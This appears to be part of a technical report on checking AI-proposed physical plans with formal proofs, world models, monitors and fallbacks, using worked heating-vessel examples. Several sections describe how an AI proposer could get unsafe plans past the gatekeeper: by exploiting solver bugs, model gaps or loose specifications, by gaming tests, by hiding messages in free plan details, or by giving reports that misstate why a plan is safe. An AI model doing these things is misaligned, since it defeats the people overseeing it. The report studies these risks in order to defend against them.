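When the monitor finds a violation, a fallback takes over, such as a controller that lands the drone or a valve that shuts off the hot water. The monitor can report a violation only after it has begun, so there must be enough time left for the fallback to work.

Suppose a running bath cools the tank by 0.5 °C a minute, starting from 56 °C. The water reaches the lower limit of 50 °C after 12 minutes, so a monitor with hourly readings may detect the problem far too late. With a reading every minute, it raises the alarm within two minutes, which leaves about ten minutes for the fallback. Closing a valve works in that time, but turning up a heater that adds only 2 °C an hour would not.

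For the handover to be safe, four things must hold:

- The sensors reveal the violation, and the monitor checks them often enough.
- Something limits how fast the state can change even when the original premise is false.
- The fallback is safe from every state that the machine could have reached by the time it takes over.
- The fallback doesn't rely on the part or the assumption that has just failed.

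For a drone near a wall, these conditions give a minimum distance:

distance ≥ v(t₁ + t₂) + s,

where v is the greatest speed towards the wall, t₁ the time to detect the violation, t₂ the time to switch, and s the distance the fallback needs to stop. With v = 4 m/s, t₁ = 0.2 s, t₂ = 0.3 s and s = 1.5 m, the plan has to keep the drone at least 3.5 m away.

The values of v and s are also premises about the physical world, since they must hold in winds stronger than the certificate assumed. But they are weaker than the original premise, so they are easier to support. Some plans pass a point after which no fallback works, such as when a chemical reaction begins to run away. The monitor for such a plan has to finish its checks before that point.

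### What regulators accept in place of proof

For decades, regulators have accepted simulations as safety evidence based on the methods' track record, without asking for guaranteed error bounds. In aviation this is called certification by analysis. US rules for large aircraft let a manufacturer show flight performance by calculation if the calculation is based on test results and is as accurate as testing. They allow structural analysis alone only for types of structure for which experience has shown the method to be reliable.

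NASA (2024) highly recommends its current simulation standard, NASA-STD-7009B, for simulations that support critical decisions. Many of the standard's 43 requirements only oblige projects to record information such as the intended use, assumptions, acceptance criteria and known defects. Projects can drop or change requirements with approval. A handbook from NASA (2026) explains how to apply the standard and adds guidance on AI models.

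The standard also grades the evidence from 0 to 4. For validation, level 2 means that important results compare favourably with measurements from a similar system. Level 4 means that all results compare favourably with measurements from the real system, in its real environment and over its full range of operation. NASA asks projects to identify the domain of validation, the region of inputs in which the comparison is favourable. This domain plays the same role as R in the premise about δ.

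For a comparison to be favourable, the uncertainty intervals of the simulation and the measurement must at least overlap. Suppose a simulation of the tank gives a peak of 60 ± 3 °C and a measurement gives 65 ± 3 °C. The intervals overlap between 62 and 63 °C, so the comparison meets this minimum. The true peak could still be 68 °C, which is above the safety limit and 8 degrees above the simulated value. A project can set stricter criteria, and a proof would need them.

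For fluid flow and heat, engineers use V&V 20, ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers reaffirmed this edition in 2021 and now calls the standard VVUQ 20. It comes closer to estimating δ, because it produces a number for the model error. The engineer subtracts the measured value D from the simulated value S and combines the uncertainties from the numerical method, the inputs and the measurement:

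E = S − D, u² = u_num² + u_input² + u_D².

The model error then probably lies near E, within a range set by u. If S is 59.4 °C, D is 58.8 °C and the three uncertainties are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 °C, the model error is about 0.6 ± 0.4 °C. The 0.4 °C is a standard uncertainty, not a limit, so the model error can be larger than 1.0 °C.

This result applies to one variable at one validation point, where the simulation reproduces the conditions of an experiment. A newer standard, VVUQ 20.1, combines several variables, places or times in one assessment (ASME, 2026). A certificate needs a limit for every state in a region, so it also needs an argument about the conditions between the experiments.

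On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185, the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so it cannot take effect before the end of 2026. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers' test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria.

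In March, Japan's representative explained that the regulation relies more on the safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service than on fixed pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A June proposal, listed under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool. Regulators are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle rules. Their unsettled questions include uncertainties and safety margins, according to another GlobalAutoRegs report. A certificate would have to quantify both.

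### Whether engineering models can carry guarantees

Some researchers doubt that the word "guarantee" belongs in this field. In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2024) asked colleagues what they found unclear about proofs in engineering. Mathematician Jobst Heitzig replied that people can only prove things about a formal model. Since every model is wrong to some extent, Heitzig found it unclear what such a proof guarantees.

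Other sceptics add that engineers' figures for how often drones crash or bridges fail come mostly from past experience, and that engineers themselves treat them as estimates. There are two reasons for this. First, a model can omit an effect nobody has thought of, and if the effect never appeared in the tests, it is missing from δ too. Second, nobody can measure the starting state of a complicated system exactly, and the factor e^(Lt) magnifies the error.

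Omohundro answers that engineers already rely on such models when lives are at stake. Their handbooks contain many differential equations for gears, bearings and springs, with tables of measured constants. The models combine basic physics with experiments, and better physics reduces the number of experiments needed. Omohundro argues that because people already rely on these calculations, the calculations should come with mathematical proofs, as in the European tradition of verified numerical computing. In Omohundro's view, the American habit of having an expert look over the code has led to failures and deaths.

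Omohundro has the better case on numerical error, since a guaranteed bound could have exposed the error in the Sleipner A platform's design. Uncertainty about the starting state is also manageable when the set X can include it and the dynamics do not spread it too far. But a proof does not cover effects that the equations leave out, as with the car whose certificate assumed a dry road. Heitzig suggests handling uncertainty by considering the worst case instead of assigning probabilities, and a differential inclusion does this for every error up to δ.

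Omohundro's example of a failed model comes from computer memory. Programmers treat a memory chip as a grid of bits that change only when a program writes to them. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain cells over and over until electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring cells. An attacker can use this to extract cryptographic keys, even if every proof about the program is valid. Omohundro proposes to model the interference formally and then rewrite programs so that they provably avoid the access patterns that cause it. This would be an improvement, since the new proof would rest on equations that physicists have tested more thoroughly. But it would still assume that those equations fit the chips in use, which vary and age, so someone would have to measure how well they fit.

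## Accepting or rejecting a plan proposed by an AI

An AI that proposes a heating schedule or a flight path can supply a safety proof with it. Someone then has to decide whether the machine should carry out the plan. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a general scheme for such decisions, in which an AI's output has no effect on the world until it passes a check. The check has three components:

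- The world model describes mathematically what the output would do to the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or at least gives a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of failure.

For the hot-water tank, the equation and the permitted room temperatures are the world model, and the range from 50 to 65 °C is the specification. Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, calls the check a gatekeeper. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the proposal, he explains that the AI may do any computation but must deliver a proof with its solution. The gatekeeper accepts the solution only if the proof is valid, so the scheme can work even if nobody understands how the AI found the plan.

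### What the proposal requires of the model

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate those effects. A model over-approximates a system if it allows everything the system can do, and possibly more. For example, a tank model that lets the room temperature vary between 15 and 20 °C over-approximates a room that stays between 17 and 19 °C. The extra temperatures use up some of the safety margin but cannot lead to a false guarantee, whereas leaving out a temperature that the room does reach can.

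The model also has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty comes with probabilities, such as the known statistics of gusts at an airfield. Under Knightian uncertainty, nobody can assign probabilities, for example to what the tank's owner will do next, so the verifier has to consider every possibility that the model allows.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. Level 1 covers neural networks that are trained to imitate the world and that nobody can interpret. Level 3 covers models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 covers models formally verified to be sound simplifications of the fundamental laws of physics. Verifying such a model would take an enormous amount of computation.

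If the model may be wrong, the guarantee is weaker for longer plans. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000 per minute, a day-long plan is safe with probability at least 87%. Like the limit δ on model error, ε has to come from measurements.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. How much this helps depends on how easy the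 assumption is to test. An engineer can test a cooling rate with a thermometer and a clock, but nobody has an equally simple test for a model of human behaviour.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) based its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by David Dalrymple, on this idea. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Part of the programme was to fund machine-learning research so that specialised AI systems could learn to write the models and proofs.

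ARIA stopped selecting a team for this strand in 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive soon without it. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose no applicant.

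In the new programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann, by then the director, moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools that help people and AI agents write, store and check formal models and proofs. Ammann also gives a political reason: timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

The programme is focusing on cybersecurity first. Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once communicated over dedicated wires but now use the internet. Work on energy, transport and medical devices is planned for later, as the tools mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so its first demonstrations will probably concern software, where a proof depends far less on measurements such as a cooling rate.

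### Six steps to a decision

An engineer who receives a physical plan from an AI can work through the decision in this order:

1. Fix the world model and the specification before seeing the plan. The people responsible for the plant should write them or approve them line by line, including the range of every uncertain quantity. An AI that chose the model as well as the plan could choose a model in which its plan is safe. A separate AI can still help by looking for gaps, for example by generating cases in which two draft specifications disagree.
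2. Receive the plan and its certificate as data, in a format that the checker already reads. Refuse any definitions that the proposer adds. Record a checksum of the plan, so that the proof and the machine's controller refer to the same file.
3. Run the checker on your own computer. If it rejects the certificate, the plan goes back to the proposer.
4. List the axioms and the unproved premises, as in the checklist for the trusted base. Each premise about the physical world needs a measurement behind it.
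5. Compare the total error with the safety margin. The total includes the solver's error, the rounding error and the model error, in their worst combination.
6. Set up the monitor and the fallback before the plan starts, and decide when the approval expires. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

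The first step takes the most human work, but the same model and specification can be used for many plans. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this an advantage over tests that a developer has to repeat for every new AI system.

### A heating plan that passes the checker and fails the comparison

Suppose an AI proposes a plan for a small laboratory vessel that must not exceed 80 °C. The model is

T′ = −k(T − 20) + u,

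where T is the vessel's temperature and the room is at 20 °C. The cooling rate k is 0.01 per second, and the heater alone would warm the vessel by u = 0.56 °C per second. The vessel starts at 20 °C, so

T(t) = 20 + 56(1 − e^(−0.01t)).

The temperature rises towards 20 + u/k = 76 °C but never reaches it, which leaves a margin of 4 °C. If the solver's guaranteed error is 0.02 °C, the certificate easily passes, and a solver a hundred times more accurate would not change the decision.

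The values of u and k matter far more. Suppose the engineer knows each of them only to within 5%.

| What differs from the model | Temperature approached | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.0 °C | Yes |
| Solver error of 0.02 °C | 76.02 °C | Yes |
| Heater output 5% high | 78.8 °C | Yes |
| Cooling rate 5% low | 78.9 °C | Yes |
| Heater output 5% high and cooling rate 5% low | 81.9 °C | No |

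The engineer must refuse the plan, even though every line of its proof is valid. Testing the errors one at a time would have missed the problem. Adding up their separate effects gives 81.7 °C, which is slightly too low because u/k grows by a factor of 1.05/0.95.

It is safer to put these ranges into the model at the first step, with u between 0.532 and 0.588 and k between 0.0095 and 0.0105. The safety claim is then false, so it has no valid proof. A sound checker must therefore reject whatever the AI submits, even if nobody remembers to do the comparison by hand.

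The AI or the engineer can repair the plan in several ways:

- Reduce u to 0.54. The worst case is then 79.7 °C.
- Measure the cooling rate more carefully. If k is at most 1.5% low, the original plan also stays below 79.7 °C.
- Stop after five minutes. In the worst case the vessel passes 80 °C only after about six minutes, and at five it is at 78.3 °C.
- Add a switch that turns the heater off at 78 °C. Even in the worst case the vessel needs more than a minute to get from 78 to 80 °C, so the switch has time to act. The claim then depends on the thermometer and the switch.

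The room temperature is also a premise, although it appears in the equation as a constant. Each extra degree in the room raises the final temperature by one degree. With u at 0.54 and the room at 21 °C, the worst case is 80.7 °C, and the repaired plan fails as well.

### When the proposer is a capable optimiser

Suppose the laboratory has run a hundred plans, all designed by cautious people to settle at 76 °C or below, and the model was never wrong by more than 3 °C. Now an AI has to get the vessel as hot as the rules allow. If it uses the nominal values of u and k, it will choose u = 0.6, which takes the vessel towards exactly 80 °C, the limit. A heater that is 1% too strong would then push the vessel over the limit. Model errors of up to 3 °C were harmless in the first hundred plans because each left a margin of at least 4 °C.

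An optimiser also tends to find plans that the simulator gets wrong. Suppose the simulator is off by 0.1 °C on 9,999 of 10,000 candidate plans, but makes the last look 10 °C cooler than it is. Its average error is about 0.1 °C, which is excellent, but a search for the most powerful heating that still looks safe may well choose that last plan.

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) expresses this bias as an inequality. Let J(θ, ξ) be the true score of a controller θ in a world with physical parameters ξ, and let Ĵ(θ) be its score in a simulator that samples those parameters. Then

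E[max Ĵ(θ)] ≥ max E[J(θ, ξ)],

where each maximum is over all controllers. On average, the best score found in simulation is at least as high as the best average score that any controller can really achieve. This is true even if the errors in the simulator's parameters are unbiased, meaning that they are as likely to help as to hurt, because the search keeps the controllers that the errors helped.

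Results in a learned simulator can differ greatly from those in another physics model. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking controllers inside neural networks that predict a four-legged robot's next state, then tested the controllers in a separate physics model built with MuJoCo. In one set of tests, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes simulated by the networks ended in a fall, but all 80 episodes in the physics model did. The recorded data contained no falls, so the networks had hardly learned to predict one. The failed controllers also strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the robot's original controller.

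Singh also made 18 copies of a network that had produced walking controllers and trained each a little further on data from the physics model. All 18 became more accurate at predicting the robot's state one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced controllers that failed, including the three with the lowest short-range error.

Singh does not know why greater accuracy went with worse walking. All the copies come from one network and none of the tests used a real robot, so other systems may behave differently. A more useful check was to take a controller already known to work, run it inside each copy and see how well it did. A team with a new machine may not have such a controller.

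Training gives little sign that a simulator's physics is wrong. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) reports that learning went about as well in models whose mass was wrong by 10%, 30% or 100% as in the correct one. The error would show up only after training, on hardware with the correct mass.

A strategy that works almost perfectly in simulation can prove weaker on real hardware. In *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026), a robot learned to turn a cube to a required position and succeeded in 99.2% of simulated episodes. The real robot reached 19 of 25 goals, or 76%, and needed about three times as many control steps. It often pivoted the cube on a corner, a move in which small errors in the contact geometry matter most.

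In a study of a robotic fish, the designers found and closed the loophole. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple fluid model in which thrust depends on (Af)², where A is the size of the tail stroke and f is its frequency. In this model, a 20-degree stroke once a second produces the same thrust as a 5-degree stroke four times a second. Without constraints, the controller settled on a fast flutter, for which nobody had validated the model. Limiting the motor's speed did not help, because the controller made the strokes smaller and more frequent.

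Maloney and colleagues then restricted commands to frequencies within the validated range. They expected the flutter to fail on the real fish but had not established that it would. In an outdoor pool, the real fish came within 5 cm of 11 of 22 fixed targets. A certificate can apply a similar restriction by requiring the safe set to lie within R, the region where measurements support the model. A plan that leaves R then fails the check.

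### What an optimiser can still exploit

Requiring a proof protects against an AI that searches for plans that will pass, in a way that testing cannot. Suppose a test wrongly passes one unsafe plan in 1,000. An AI that submits 1,000 unsafe plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if the test's mistakes are independent. A sound proof checker never accepts a false claim, however many plans the AI submits and however it chooses them. The AI could still get an unsafe plan accepted by exploiting software bugs, gaps in the physical model or loose specifications.

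When an AI proposes the plan, bugs that ordinary users would never notice become important. Flow* wrongly reported a run as safe when the limit fell in a gap of about a ten-millionth. A human designer would rarely land in such a gap, but an AI that pushes every plan up to the limit might. Fountoulakis and colleagues audited five routines and found code written for the test matrices in four of them. They cite a warning by other numerical analysts that an AI is more likely than a human developer to game tests aggressively. That risk is another reason to accept nothing but data from the proposer.

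A gap in the model is harder to close because the checker cannot detect it. The vessel's equation has only one temperature, so a plan with two heaters could keep the thermometer at 78 °C while the liquid boils at the other end, and the proof would still be valid. The engineer has to ask which effects the model leaves out and whether the AI's plan could make them large. If earlier plans used one heater and the new one uses two, the old measurements are no longer enough.

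Loose specifications can lead to the same behaviour. A plan can stay within a limit of 80 °C and still heat the glass so quickly that it cracks. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. A measurable proxy for harm can work well in normal use but fail as soon as something optimises against it.

One option is to choose a specification that needs no subtle judgement. Hatfield-Dodds criticised Omohundro and Max Tegmark for suggesting that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, since biologists are far from being able to do that. Omohundro replied that they had meant something simpler, a machine that provably makes only the sequences on a list approved by a safety board. A laboratory can similarly limit heating plans to constant power from one heater.

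The AI can also choose among safe plans, and it could use details that don't affect safety to pass a hidden message to whoever reads the plan. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. For the vessel, the task could be to find the highest safe constant power, rounded down to two decimal places.

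### What a checked proof says about its explanation

People usually receive a formal proof together with an explanation in ordinary language, and it is tempting to assume that checking one also checks the other. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* gives a small example of why it doesn't. Its claim is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1.

A user gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof, which factored the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 this product is −1, but the left side is 1. The model returned a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The claim is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the user's argument is still wrong.

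The paper, from October 2026, finds similar differences in OpenAI's proof that Navier–Stokes flows can break down. One step of the prose proof controls the derivatives of a function using four additional derivatives of the input. The corresponding Lean theorem uses five, so it is weaker. The two versions also bound a pressure term by different formulas, derived by different arguments. These differences don't cast doubt on the theorem, which Lean has checked, but someone who wants to reuse a step from the prose has to check that step separately.

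An AI's report can explain a plan's safety differently from the proof. Suppose the AI reports that the vessel is safe because a fan comes on at 75 °C, but the Lean proof relies only on the heater's low power. The plan is safe, but a technician who believes the report may later fit a stronger heater and count on the fan, which the proof never used. The operator should therefore take the reasons for safety from the proof's formal premises and treat the report as an unchecked summary.

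The formal statement can also differ from what the engineer meant. If a mistake in the file requires the vessel to start both below 20 °C and above 25 °C, no starting state qualifies. Lean will then accept a proof that the vessel stays below any temperature at all. Two tests catch many errors of this kind:

- Prove that at least one realistic starting state and disturbance satisfy all the conditions.
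- Take a plan that is obviously unsafe, such as u = 1, which heads for 120 °C, and prove that it violates the specification.

No program can do this comparison reliably for every text. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a computer program will ever stop, which no computer can do for every program. That result concerns arbitrary texts, whereas the statement for a heating plan fits on a page, and an engineer who knows the vessel can read it.

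### AI-written proofs and what they make cheaper

In December 2025, Kleppmann expected AI to bring formal verification from the fringe into mainstream software engineering (*Prediction*, 2025). AI wrote very long proofs the following year, and Fountoulakis and colleagues list several examples. Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, largely without human help. In October 2026, the company Axiom completed a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The Lean version has about 43.1 million lines and took 24 days. Mathematicians and engineers directed the AI agents, which built on existing formal work.

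Axiom's proof is nearly a thousand times as long as the proof of Immler's verified ODE solver, which has about 45,000 lines. The length of a correctness proof is therefore no longer a good reason to leave a solver or a checker unverified. AI can also search for barrier functions, as in the system by Cao and colleagues, and fill gaps in libraries of numerical theorems.

Those gaps are still large. Fountoulakis and colleagues examined four widely used collections of Lean problems used to measure how well AI proves theorems, and found that only one of the 7,091 problems concerned a numerical method. Success in group theory suggests that AI can do this work too, but few people have asked it to.

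Proof checkers may also help train the AI. Dalrymple points out in the ARIA interview that a trusted kernel gives feedback that is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because the AI must prove correctness for every case. The kernel itself then becomes a target for cheating, as it was for Kumar's invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

Even when proofs become easier to produce, someone still has to decide whether 80 °C is the right limit, measure k and u, repeat the measurements as the heater ages, and read the final statement. According to Ammann's thesis, as verification grows, trust concentrates in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, so people need to audit those. If certifying a plant once took ten weeks, eight for the proof and two for the measurements and the specification, and AI now does the proof in a day, the job still takes more than two weeks. Nearly all of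 that time goes into work that no proof assistant can check.

AI can help with some of this work by suggesting missing effects or designing an experiment. Lean's kernel can check a proof that relies on these suggestions, but it can't detect whether a premise is false. Ammann leaves open how much help people can safely take from AI, since that depends on how reliable and well aligned the systems are.

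### When the gate refuses too much

Dalrymple accepts that sound bounds may turn out too loose to justify a plan. In that case the gatekeeper blocks the plan, and the project delivers nothing useful but does no harm.

Critics doubt that useful bounds are achievable. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who had attended the workshop where the original paper took shape, called it "risible" to claim that they are feasible, and added that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This second objection overlooks that the guarantee is conditional. A proof about the vessel assumes a range for k, and the monitor checks whether the vessel is behaving as it should if k is within that range.

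The first objection is stronger for some systems than for others. Validated solvers already give useful bounds for systems with a handful of variables, but nobody can compute such bounds for the turbulent flow around a desk fan. According to the essay, the approach suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots.

People will also go around a gate that blocks too many good plans. Hatfield-Dodds argues that explicitly programmed, verified software would be uncompetitive at the tasks machine learning does best. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have an incentive to disregard a costly safety measure. A blocked plan also costs money, and an operator who has watched the gate block nine harmless plans will be tempted to override it on the tenth. So a loose bound is harmless only as long as the operator cannot run the plan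 without approval or does not want to.

Fewer plans are refused if the certificate has less to cover. In the arrangement the essay describes, a cautious backup controller is ready to take over, so the proof for the AI's controller only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system back to safety. Such a short proof avoids most of the growth in the error bounds. The backup must work from every state in which it might take over, so the arrangement suits a vessel with a cut-off switch better than a rocket during launch.

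Better measurements can also turn a refusal into an approval. Suppose the operator has already run the refused plan a hundred times in a room at 20 °C, and the vessel has always settled close to 76 °C. Those runs are strong evidence about this plan, though weak evidence about a new plan chosen by an optimiser. The final temperature depends only on the ratio u/k, which can be calculated directly from the logged temperatures. If the logs show that the ratio is at most 2% above the modelled value, the worst case drops from 81.9 to 77.1 °C. The engineer can put the narrower range for u/k into the model, and the same plan will pass for as long as the vessel and heater stay in that condition.
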